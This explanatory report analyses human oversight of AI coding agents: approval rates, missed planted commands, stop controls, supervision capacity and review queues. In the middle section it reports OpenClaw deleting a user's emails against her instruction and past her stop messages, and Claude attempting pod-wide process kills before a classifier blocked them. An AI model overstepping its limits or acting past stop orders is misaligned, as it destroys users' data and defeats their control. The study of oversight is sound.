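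The survey probably overstates how careful people are, as Salerno and colleagues acknowledge for the question about becoming less careful. In a separate question, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, well above the share who said they read requests carefully. About 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. Reading selectively is sensible if a quick glance is enough to tell which requests are risky. The planted commands in Anthropic's study were supposed to be clearly dangerous, but a glance was evidently not enough for most testers to recognize them.

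### What an approval rate can show

The 97% approval rate doesn't establish whether users read the prompts. When nearly all prompts are harmless, even someone who reads every one will approve nearly all of them. Anthropic takes the rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex, which may well be true.

With *p* again the share of proposed actions that are harmful, and *r* and *f* the shares of harmful and harmless ones that the person refuses, the overall share of refusals is

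$$pr + (1 - p)f$$

When dangerous commands are rare, a user who catches all of them can have almost the same approval rate as one who catches none. Suppose one approval prompt in 1,000 is for a dangerous command, and the user refuses 3% of the harmless ones, perhaps because they want the job done differently. They approve 96.9% of all prompts if they catch every dangerous command and 97.0% if they catch none.

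Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's automated reviewer approved about 99% of real requests to act outside an agent's restricted workspace, but rejected 90% of artificial test cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions.

Judging a reviewer therefore requires both *r* and *f*, and *signal detection theory* is the standard way to combine them. A *hit* is a refused dangerous command, and a *false alarm* is a refused harmless one, so *r* is the hit rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. The theory assumes that prompts vary in how suspicious they look to the person. Harmless prompts follow a bell curve, and dangerous prompts follow a second curve of the same width, shifted toward the suspicious end. The person refuses any prompt that looks more suspicious than some threshold.

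*Sensitivity*, written *d′*, is the distance between the centers of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. At zero, the person can't tell dangerous commands from harmless ones. The *criterion*, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. A positive criterion means that the person leans toward approving. Both come from the two rates:

$$d' = z(r) - z(f) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(r) + z(f)\,]$$

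Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and smaller proportions give negative values.

Anthropic reports how often its testers refused the dangerous command but not how often they refused harmless ones. As a stand-in, take the 3% of prompts that Claude Code users refuse in ordinary work. With *r* = 0.136 and *f* = 0.03,

$$d' = -1.10 - (-1.88) \approx 0.8 \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}(-1.10 - 1.88) \approx 1.5$$

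On these numbers, the reviewers can partly tell dangerous commands from harmless ones, since they refuse the dangerous ones more than four times as often. But they are strongly biased toward approval. With the same sensitivity and no bias, they would refuse about 66% of dangerous commands and 34% of harmless ones. Nobody could work with an agent whose harmless commands were refused that often, so some bias toward approval is reasonable.

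The two rates come from different populations, paid testers in an artificial setting and customers doing their own work, so combining them gives an illustration, not a measurement of either group. If the testers refused 1% of harmless prompts, their sensitivity would be about 1.2; at 6%, it would be about 0.5.

The missing false-alarm rate also makes the decline during a session ambiguous. If the testers kept refusing 3% of harmless prompts, their sensitivity fell from about 0.9 to 0.2, and they had almost stopped distinguishing safe prompts from dangerous ones. But if that rate fell to 0.5%, their sensitivity didn't change and they had only become more reluctant to refuse. A clearer prompt might help in the first case. In the second, it would make more sense to reduce whatever discourages refusing, such as having to work out an alternative.

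How often dangerous commands occur matters as much as how well people spot them. Assume again that one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, and consider a million prompts:

| | Prompts | Refused | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 1,000 | 136 | 864 |
| Harmless | 999,000 | 29,970 | 969,030 |

About one in 220 refusals (136 of 30,106) stops a dangerous command. Even if the reviewer caught all 1,000 dangerous commands, only one refusal in 31 would stop one. The user therefore rarely notices a benefit from refusing, while each refusal interrupts the work.

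Reading the prompts also takes time. At ten seconds per prompt, a user would spend almost three hours reading for each dangerous command that came up. Skipping the prompts is reasonable if the worst outcome is a lost scratch file, but three hours is little time to spend protecting a production database. The user clicks through the same stream of prompts in both cases.

### How far the experiment carries

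With 1,053 testers, the sampling error in the 13.6% is probably no more than about two percentage points. It is less certain how well the figure applies to real work. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than someone working on their company's code. They also knew less than an owner would about which files matter. But they knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. The planted command replaced a real one, so it may not have fit what the agent was doing. In real work, a dangerous command often looks like the natural next step, as the Docker cleanup did, and could be harder to catch.

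Because each tester received only one planted command, the experiment can't show whether every tester had about a 14% chance of noticing it, or whether 14% of testers read everything and the rest read nothing. In the second case, a company could improve its oversight a good deal by identifying its careful readers. Planting several commands per person would settle this, although people might become suspicious after the first.

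Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, in an article announcing that the product would become the default. A low score for human review supported that decision. The article doesn't include the planted commands, so readers can't judge how obvious they were. It's also not entirely clear who the testers were. The article calls them professional testers, but a chart caption quoted in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), a blog post with the same title as the article, calls them developers. The difference matters because someone who doesn't know what a command does can read it attentively and still approve it.

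Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about the security of AI tools, accepts that constantly asking users for confirmation doesn't produce safe behavior, but points out that the classifier missed 11% of the commands. He also wants more independent verification, mainly of Anthropic's separate claims about resisting instructions that attackers hide in web pages and files.

Anthropic's comparison covers only average users. Its earlier post concedes that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews and approves every action manually. The August article still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That advice is consistent with the experiment only if people read a few important prompts much better than a long stream of routine ones, which the experiment didn't test.

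No independent team appears to have repeated the study. In the closest experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), participants did far better. People from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and shopping. One group of 34 had to allow or deny each of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. The group refused 142 of 238 of these excessive actions (59.7%) and allowed 94.1% of the actions that the task required.

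Both rates come from the same people, so no stand-in is needed here. Sensitivity is about 1.8 and the criterion about 0.7, so these participants could tell the two kinds of action apart much better than the illustration suggests for Anthropic's testers, and they leaned less toward approval. Their sensitivity would have been higher without one item, a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 participants allowed. The study defined this call as excessive, but many people would welcome it.

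Several differences could explain the gap between 60% and 14%. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, with the amount, recipient or data involved. Participants had no other work to do, and complacency in the older automation experiments appeared only when people had competing tasks. They answered 18 prompts, too few for much fatigue. The prevalence effect also helped them, because 39% of the actions were unwanted. Nearly nine in ten refusals in the study stopped an unwanted action. If only one action in 1,000 had been unwanted, about one refusal in 100 would have done so, even if participants had kept the same hit and false-alarm rates.

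Another of Yan's results suggests that the number of prompts isn't the only reason people approve actions they don't want. One group set rules in advance and saw prompts only for the kinds of action they had marked "ask". They answered about 11 prompts each instead of 18, yet they approved 67% of the unwanted actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action. The rules determined which prompts people saw, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable. Still, in 24 of 56 cases, people who had said beforehand that they would never want a particular action allowed it when the prompt appeared.

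Most other work on approval fatigue with agents assumes how quickly reviewers get worse. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of prompts, after which the catch rate falls by two percentage points per prompt to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25 prompts, more dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw every action (57%) than when the reviewer saw only the riskiest 64% (42%).

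Turan says that the shape of the decline is an assumption and calls for a study with people. Anthropic's testers did worse when fresh, at 17%, than Turan's simulated reviewer did when exhausted. If real reviewers are that weak from the start, cutting the number of prompts would help much less than it does in the simulation. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) proposes a redesigned approval prompt, but it also leaves measuring how many dangerous actions people catch with it to future work.

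### Why plans may get more scrutiny

The 39% rejection rate for plans is 13 times the rate for single commands, but part of the difference may have nothing to do with whether people read what they are asked to approve. A plan proposes how to do the job, and rejecting it can simply mean asking for another draft. Suppose 40% of plans don't suit a user, who rejects 90% of those and 5% of the rest. That user rejects 39% of plans overall. If only 10% of plans were unsuitable, the same user would reject 13.5%.

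There are also reasons to think people examine plans more closely than commands. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares what products show users when asking for approval. Plans and before-and-after views of file edits provide the most information, while the typical command prompt, a single line of raw text, provides the least. A plan is also written in terms of the user's goal, which the user knows best, whereas judging a command takes technical knowledge and sometimes requires reading a script.

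Timing and frequency may also matter. Users typically read a plan before the work starts, when the task is fresh in their minds and changing direction wouldn't waste any work. Prompts to approve commands appear dozens or hundreds of times a day, often while the user is busy with something else.

None of the published figures separates these explanations. Anthropic could start by reporting how often users reject file edits, which it probably already has data on. Like command prompts, edit prompts appear one at a time during the work, but they show as much detail as a plan. If users reject edits nearly as rarely as commands, the extra detail is unlikely to be the main reason they respond differently to plans. A stronger test would plant the same mistake in a plan for some people and in a command for others, then count how many in each group catch it. The Docker mistake would work well for this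 because a plan could include "delete all unused volumes, including stored data" where the command shows only `--volumes`.

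## Can a person stop an agent in time?

When someone has approved a bad command, or the agent never asked, the last chance to prevent harm is to stop the agent while it works. This helps only if the person is faster than the damage. Counting from the moment the harmful action begins, the condition is

$$t_\text{notice} + t_\text{understand} + t_\text{decide} + t_\text{halt} < t_\text{harm}$$

A person has to notice the agent's action, understand that it is wrong, decide to stop it and make the stop take effect before the harm becomes serious. How long the first three steps take depends on the person and on what the screen shows. The fourth depends mostly on the software and can take longer than people expect.

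### How much an interruption can save

If an agent deletes a database with one command that finishes in a second, nobody can read and understand the command in time to stop it. A rule, an approval prompt or an automated check has to stop it before it runs. Anthropic describes an internal case in which Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of containers that run together on a cluster) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. The permission classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

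Now suppose an agent deletes 2,000 emails one at a time, at five a second, which takes 400 seconds. If the owner stops it after 90 seconds, 450 emails are gone and 1,550 are safe. Each second cut from any of the four steps saves another five emails. But if the agent deleted 50 emails a second, it would finish in 40 seconds, and the owner would be too late to save any.

Whether saving 1,550 emails counts as stopping in time depends on what the owner stands to lose. If the emails are about equally valuable, the owner has prevented more than three quarters of the damage. If only one matters and it is equally likely to be anywhere in the order, there is a 22.5% chance that it was among the 450 lost.

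Stopping an agent partway through a task can also cause problems. If it is stopped while moving customer records between two databases, it may have removed some from the first without yet writing them to the second. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) argues that the value of a stop control depends on how it handles actions in progress, including whether the agent should abort at once or finish the current step.

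Noticing a mistake may take up most of the time needed to stop an agent. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 people at a large technology company, eleven of whom used agents several times a day. Ten said they often watch the agent for mistakes, and one had caught it looking in the wrong folder and stopped it. But eleven also switch to other work while they wait, and they find it hard to predict whether a run will take five seconds or an hour. One participant missed the end of runs "all the time" even though they were looking out for it. The paper also cites a long-standing design guideline that people lose attention after about ten seconds of waiting. In the email example, the agent would have made 50 deletions by then.

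### What a stop command stops

A typed "stop" is normally just text for the model to read, so it works only if the harness passes it on and the model responds by issuing no more tool calls. A stop key goes to the harness, which can end the loop whatever the model would have done next. Ending the process shuts down the harness. None of these is certain to stop work the agent has already handed to another program.

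Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code shows how much the choice matters. (A *subagent* in the table is a second agent that the first one starts to do part of the task.)

| What the user does | What happens | What can keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Types "stop" and presses Enter | The model gets the message once the current tool calls finish | The current calls, and anything the model does next |
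| Presses Ctrl+Enter to send the message at once | The model gets the message sooner | Shell commands and subagents, which move to the background |
| Presses Esc | The current turn ends | Background commands and background subagents, which have their own controls |
| Exits Claude Code | The session ends, along with its background commands | Other sessions that the user has put in the background |

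The difference is greatest when a single tool call does many things. If the agent deletes the 2,000 emails with one script instead of 2,000 separate calls, a "stop" typed after 90 seconds takes effect only after the script has finished and every email is gone, while pressing Esc at the same moment saves 1,550. Esc may also come too late for a slow script, because Claude Code normally moves a command that outlasts its time limit to the background instead of ending it. The user then has to find it in the task list. Stopping background subagents requires another shortcut, which the user has to press twice within three seconds, according to Anthropic.

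OpenAI's Codex used to end background shells whenever the user interrupted a turn. A March 2026 change, *Preserve background terminals on interrupt and rename cleanup command to /stop*, left them running and gave users a separate command to end them. The developer friel-openai explained that the old behavior surprised people running a web server or file watcher in the background. The change suits users who interrupt an agent to correct its approach, since they usually want to keep the server running. But a user who interrupts it to prevent a disaster wants everything to stop, and may not remember that this now takes two commands.

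Stopping an agent is even less certain when the work runs on someone else's computer. Under the Model Context Protocol, the agent's software sends a cancellation notice to the server that is carrying out the tool call. The server "should" stop, but it may ignore the notice if the work is already finished or can't be canceled, and the notice may arrive too late. *Cancellation*, a Model Context Protocol guide for programmers who build such servers in Ruby, explains that the software kit does not forcibly end a tool's code. A long-running tool has to check for a cancellation itself and exit early, so it runs to the end if its programmer never wrote that check.

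A user who cancels an action may not find out if it happened anyway. Under the protocol, the agent's software is supposed to ignore any response that arrives after a cancellation, so a payment could go through while the screen shows a canceled request. To be sure, the user has to check the bank account or database directly.

### The OpenClaw email deletions

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through chat apps. In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked hers to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it "don't action until I tell you to," but it started deleting emails.

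Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's explanation and describes a screenshot of the exchange. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, including one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that she killed the processes there. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an incident entry with a machine-written summary, puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

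The first safeguard to fail was one Yue had set in advance, an instruction not to act. The same request had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered *compaction*, in which the harness condenses earlier parts of a conversation to make room for more, and the instruction was lost. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had also deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's settings.

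Yue's stop messages probably failed because of their wording. According to Tom's Hardware, commenters told her that OpenClaw had a built-in response to a plain "stop". Her messages were longer. The notes for test release 2026.2.24 (OpenClaw, 2026) list new stop phrases, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", and support for punctuation at the end, as in "STOP OPENCLAW!!!". The stated purpose of the code change, OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, was to catch emergency stop messages more reliably. Neither the notes nor the code change mentions Yue, but the timing and the phrases suggest that the software had treated her orders as ordinary chat.

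All three of Yue's orders are now on the list of stop phrases in OpenClaw's *FAQ*. A message that isn't on the list still goes to the model, by default the next time the model is about to run. The public record doesn't establish whether Yue's messages waited in a queue or reached the model without changing what it did. A fixed list can't cover everything a frightened person might type, and OpenClaw matches a phrase only when it is the whole message, so "Stop, those are my tax records" would go to the model.

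Yue reacted quickly. She had noticed by 6:00 and was giving orders by 6:01. More than a minute passed between her first order and her last, and she still had to get to the computer, so halting the agent probably took longer than noticing, understanding and deciding together. Nobody appears to have published how many emails she lost after 6:01, so the number a working stop would have saved is unknown. The account comes from one person's posts and screenshots, which the news reports repeat.

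*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to build stop mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, so that they work regardless of what the model does. It also recommends steps between letting an agent run and shutting it down, such as slowing, pausing or isolating it. Slowing would suit someone like Yue, who could see that something odd was happening but wanted to ask about it first. In the email example, if the agent slowed from five deletions a second to one every ten seconds, it would delete only six emails while the owner took a minute to think.

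### How long agents run and how often people interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) drew on two sources. The first was records from Claude Code, where the researchers could follow whole sessions, but only in one product, which people use mostly for programming. The second was a sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, through which other companies build on its models. This sample covered thousands of customers and many kinds of work, but the researchers couldn't link the calls into sessions, so each call had to be judged separately. They used Claude to do this because privacy rules kept them from reading the underlying data.

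The study measures Claude Code's work in *turns*, which begin when Claude starts working and end when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The rise was smooth across model releases, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that it came not only from better models but also from users trusting the agent more and giving it more ambitious tasks. The length has fallen somewhat since mid-January, perhaps because the number of users doubled or because people returned from the holidays to more narrowly defined work.

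Short and long turns are both hard to interrupt. A person who needs 90 seconds to stop an agent can't stop a 45-second turn. A 45-minute turn leaves plenty of time, but few people will watch one closely throughout, and some companies don't expect anyone to. Anthropic reports that Nuro, a self-driving technology company, has agents do research overnight and return the results for review in the morning.

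The earlier comparison of new and experienced users comes from this study. New users used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, which rose to over 40% by the time they had completed 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to around 9%.

On the public API, 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, had some human involvement, compared with 67% for the most complex tasks, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws. Both percentages are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes detected a human where none was involved. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. Across all the calls, 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in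 some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. That 0.8% amounts to about 8,000 actions in this sample, which a person would have had to stop before they took effect.

The study also asked why turns stopped early, using 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. Claude sorted the reasons into groups, of which these were the most common:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
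|---|---|---|---|
| To let the user choose an approach | 35% | To correct Claude or tell it a technical detail it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostics | 21% | Claude took too long, got stuck or did too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
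| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The listed reasons for interrupting don't include preventing harm. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, and the list leaves out about a third of interruptions. But most of the listed interruptions look like ordinary steering or impatience, so the interruption rate is a poor measure of how well people catch dangerous actions.

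### Are experienced users watching more closely?

Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users are actively monitoring the agent. It uses this interpretation to argue that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action.

Interruptions could also rise because people have stopped catching problems earlier. Consider two hypothetical users who each run 100 turns, of which 15 go wrong:

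| | Reviews each action | Approves automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Caught at an approval prompt | 8 | 0 |
| Caught by interrupting | 5 | 9 |
| Missed | 2 | 6 |

The second user interrupts 9% of turns instead of 5%, the same increase that Anthropic found, and misses three times as many problems. With other numbers, the second user could just as easily miss fewer. Telling these cases apart requires a count of the turns that should have been interrupted but weren't, which the study doesn't have.

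Agents may also do more work per turn as users improve. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a June follow-up based on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that each prompt set off around 10 actions on average and sometimes more than 100. A typical prompt led to 12 actions when the user seemed to be an expert at the task, compared with five for novices. If turns differ in the same way between experienced and new users, experienced users would interrupt more of their turns (9%, compared with 5%) but interrupt less often per action, once every 133 actions rather than once every 100. The comparison is rough, because the follow-up rated expertise at a particular task, while the February study counted users' past sessions.

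The most experienced users were also unusually heavy users. The figures on automatic approval cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the study's publication had averaged about five a day. These users may have been more willing to automate, or more inclined to interrupt, from the start.

The study notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. It adds that Claude Code at the time made new users approve actions by default, so some of the shift may reflect the product's settings. Anthropic's internal records fit less well with the idea that more experience brings more interruptions. Between August and December 2025, employees' interventions fell from 5.4 per session to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic treats both the rise in interruptions among customers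 and the fall in interventions among staff as good signs. Both could be, since a better agent needs less correcting, but then a change in the rate alone cannot show whether people are supervising well.

Anthropic could use its existing data to compare how often the same user interrupts sessions with and without automatic approval. If users who turn on automatic approval watch the agent instead of reviewing each action, they should interrupt those sessions more often than sessions without it, on tasks of similar difficulty. Finding out how many errors they miss, and how long they take to stop the ones they catch, would still require an experiment with planted errors.

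Newer figures from outside Anthropic don't show a rise in interruptions. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs, with data up to September 2026. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns in the Claude Code sessions, and that rate was stable over time, even as the share of sessions in which an agent wrote virtually all the committed code grew from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months. Anthropic's result could still hold, because it compares users by experience, and newcomers joining the *SWE-chat* dataset could hide an increase among longstanding users. The developers are also early adopters who may not resemble Claude Code's other customers.

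The two studies differ on how often Claude stops to ask for clarification. In Anthropic's data, Claude Code asked more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Baumann and colleagues found that it asked in about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted. The difference surprised them, and they don't explain it. How often an agent asks matters because, if it pauses before a doubtful action, nobody has to notice the action in time to stop it.

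The turns in *SWE-chat* were shorter than in Anthropic's study, with a median of about 20 seconds, although one in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more. Nine in ten ended in under 90 seconds, so a person who takes that long to respond could interrupt fewer than one turn in ten. The developers mostly objected after the turn, correcting the agent's work, rejecting it or reporting a failure after about 46% of prompts, roughly ten times as often as they interrupted. Correcting code that nobody has used yet usually takes some time and a second attempt, but if the agent emailed customers during the turn, they already have the emails.

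## How many agents and tasks can one person supervise?

People often start a second agent while they wait for the first. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 developers with extensive experience working this way. On average, the developers spent 45% of their coding time running sessions in parallel, most commonly three, and one had given small jobs to 20 cloud sessions. Every extra agent leaves less time for checking the others. Research on robots offers a rough estimate of how many a person can keep up with, and queueing theory predicts what happens when work arrives almost as fast as the person can check it.

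### The fan-out estimate

*Fan-out* is the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimated it from two quantities. *Neglect time* (NT) is how long a robot keeps working acceptably while its user ignores it. *Interaction time* (IT), which they called interaction effort, is what the user spends on the robot before ignoring it again. Then

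$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{NT + IT}{IT} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

If an agent runs for 10 minutes unattended and then needs a 2-minute check, fan-out is 10/2 + 1, or six agents. While the person checks one, the other five are running, and each finishes just as its turn comes up. If the check takes 8 minutes instead, fan-out is 2.25, so the person can keep up with two agents. With three, a round of checks would take 24 minutes, and each agent would sit idle for 6 of them.

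*Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) uses a slightly different formula, dividing the time a robot is active by the interaction time. If each agent stops while its user checks it, this formula gives five agents instead of six because it doesn't count the one being checked.

The formula doesn't account for how good each check is, so a person can go from supervising two agents to six by reading less of their output. Long and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure of roughly 3,200 words of output for a single user task. At the average adult reading speed of 238 words a minute, reading it all takes more than 13 minutes, so a 2-minute check covers about 15%.

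Neglect time is also harder to establish for agents. The simulated robots in this research visibly stopped when they hit a tree, but an agent that has misunderstood its task keeps working. Olsen and Goodrich describe a similar problem with a robot that gets steadily closer to its target while driving into a dead end. A 10-minute run counts as 10 minutes of neglect time only if nothing unacceptable happens during it. The agent in the disk example could delete the database in its first minute, so its neglect time is under a minute unless something blocks that command.

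Even with robots, Olsen and Wood found that neglect time, the time a robot can make progress alone, was shorter in use than in tests. Users stepped in earlier, either because they saw trouble ahead or because they didn't trust the robot to handle it.

### The cost of switching

Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into four parts: working out which robot needs attention, recalling its goals and problems, deciding what to do, and giving the command. A person supervising more robots has more to look over and more situations to recall, so interaction time rises and the simple formula overestimates fan-out. If each additional agent in the earlier example added 20 seconds to every check, the person could manage four agents instead of six.

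Measurements of how many robots one person can supervise vary a lot with the task. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that Olsen and Wood's users stopped gaining much from extra robots at about eight in a simulated search. In *Plan or not* (2014), which used a search-and-rescue task, the figure was 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that couldn't. These numbers shouldn't be applied to language-model agents, because their output takes much longer to read than a robot's position on a map.

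The developers Long and colleagues interviewed described the same problems. One "couldn't even remember what I had told Copilot" in another window. The developers most often missed errors and requests for clarification, two of the signals a supervisor most needs to see. Waiting for an agent doesn't necessarily give them time to catch up, either. Pu and colleagues point out that the wait is often short and unpredictable, while oversight tools generally assume the user has time for deliberate inspection.

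Few experiments have tested people supervising several language-model agents at once. Long and colleagues ran one with 16 developers, who spent 20 minutes on each of two small software projects. The developers had ParallelPilot for one project and only an ordinary coding assistant for the other. ParallelPilot plans which tasks can run side by side, logs each session and flags agents that need attention.

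| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Agents they would be comfortable supervising in future | 2.56 | 4.00 |

The developers did not feel significantly more in control with the tool, or more successful at redirecting an agent. The experiment also didn't require them to review any code, so it measured how many agents people could keep busy, which may be well above the number whose mistakes they could catch. The peak could also understate what people can coordinate, because each project had only six tasks and some had to wait for others. A direct test of oversight would plant the same errors in the work of one, three or six agents and count how many errors people catch.

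### When agents delegate to other agents

Fan-out assumes that the robots work independently. AI agents increasingly depend on each other, because one agent can split a job among several others and combine their results. The person then deals with only one agent, but its report covers more work, and that work can go wrong in more ways.

Mitchell and colleagues describe failures that arise between agents, when one doesn't pass on information that another needs or doesn't ask for information it needs itself. Suppose the programmer asks a lead agent to free up space on 20 servers and mentions that server 7 holds a test database. The lead agent starts 20 subagents and tells each of them to delete unused volumes, but leaves out the remark about server 7. The programmer's instruction was correct, and each subagent correctly followed the instruction it received. To find the mistake in the handoff,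 the programmer has to read what the lead agent wrote to one subagent out of 20.

Several agents can also make the same error, and Zhu and Cai list this correlated failure among the drawbacks of using more than one. Twenty subagents built on the same model may all assume that an unused volume is unneeded, so their agreement is weak evidence that the assumption is right. A supervisor who checks three of them and finds no damage learns something about carelessness, which would vary between subagents, but very little about a shared misunderstanding that does harm only on server 7.

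### Why a backlog grows near full capacity

Fan-out treats every run and every check as taking the same time. In practice, work comes in bunches, and a reviewer who could handle the average load still falls behind for a while. The single-server queue, the simplest standard model of waiting lines, shows how much this matters. If actions arrive at an average rate of λ per hour and the reviewer can handle μ per hour, the average wait before a review starts is

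$$W = \frac{\lambda}{\mu(\mu - \lambda)}$$

For a reviewer who can handle 90 actions an hour, or one every 40 seconds:

| Arrivals per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average wait | Average number waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 67% | 80 seconds | 1.3 |
| 80 | 89% | 320 seconds | 7.1 |
| 85 | 94% | 11 minutes | 16 |
| 89 | 99% | 59 minutes | 88 |

Going from 60 arrivals to 80 an hour adds a third to the work but quadruples the wait, because the reviewer's spare capacity shrinks from 30 actions an hour to 10. If a burst leaves ten extra actions in the queue, the reviewer needs about 20 minutes to clear them at 60 arrivals an hour and an hour at 80, and another burst may well arrive during that hour. At 90 arrivals an hour or more, the queue grows without limit.

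The model assumes one reviewer who reviews actions in the order they arrive and never tires or changes pace. Actions arrive independently at a steady average rate, review times vary randomly (many short ones and a few long ones), and nothing leaves the queue unreviewed. If every review took exactly 40 seconds, the waits would be half as long. If one person started several agents at once and they finished together, the waits would be longer.

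The length of the review queue also depends on what agents do while they wait. An agent that pauses for approval can't send anything else, so six such agents never put more than six actions in the queue, though a slow reviewer leaves them idle. An agent that submits its work and starts the next task can keep adding to the queue without limit, and proposed code changes often pile up this way.

The assumption least likely to hold is that the reviewer works at a steady pace. With 80 arrivals an hour, cutting the average review from 40 seconds to 30 reduces the average wait from 320 seconds to 60, and people under load often speed up instead of letting the queue grow. The developer who had three hours to deliver and planned to read nothing is an extreme case. A manager who tracks only waiting times would see an improvement even if the reviewer were refusing a smaller share of harmful actions.

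One option is to leave some slack in each supervisor's workload. In a simulation study of teams of people supervising robots, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo found that operators may be more effective when they work below their maximum capacity.

### What it takes to check AI-written code

Fan, Liu and colleagues measured the work of checking AI output in an experiment presented at CHI 2026, a conference on human-computer interaction. According to CHI 2026 map's third-party summary of their paper, *When Help Hurts*, 60 people solved three Python tasks with and without AI help. The researchers kept the language model the same but varied whether people used it through suggestions in the code, a chat window or a structured form.

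With AI, people finished faster, made fewer errors and reported a lower workload. But their stress and fatigue rose from task to task, and the researchers traced part of the rise to what they call *verification load*. They estimated this load from behavior such as failed runs, rewritten code, pauses, switches between activities, and the time before the program first compiled. The summary doesn't give the size of the effect. Participants used assistants rather than agents, mostly for one session, so the experiment can't show how months of supervising several agents would affect people.

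*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI assistance increased workload when developers were trying to understand existing code. According to the paper, this was because they still had to understand the code themselves and also had to compare the AI's account with their own. This finding may be the better guide to supervision, since a reviewer mostly reads code that already exists. The added workload was largely the same for short and long pieces of code. If that also holds for agents' work, a person who checks 20 small changes takes on that extra work 20 times, so splitting a job among many agents could make it more tiring to review even if the total amount of code stays the same.

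### Pull requests written by agents

A *pull request* is a proposed change to a project's code, which somebody normally reviews before merging it. The website GitHub records when people open, discuss and merge pull requests, so researchers can study review on a larger scale than any experiment allows. The AIDev dataset holds 932,791 pull requests by coding agents, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026).

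*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used AIDev to follow 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests, and compared each person's earlier reviews with their later ones. The median time from when a pull request was opened to when it was reviewed grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews to 36.8%. Between the first and last tenth of people's reviews, comments on specific lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review to 0.79.

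A growing queue and shorter reviews would produce this pattern. Yu and colleagues favor a version of that explanation, in which reviewers got used to approving agents' code while their workload grew. They note that the 13.5 hours were probably mostly waiting. As evidence of weaker inspection, they point out that the people whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. But better code would produce the same pattern, because reviewers who find fewer faults approve more and comment less. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality and acknowledge that they can't rule this out. They did find that approval followed a reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, which is harder to explain if agents were just improving for everyone.

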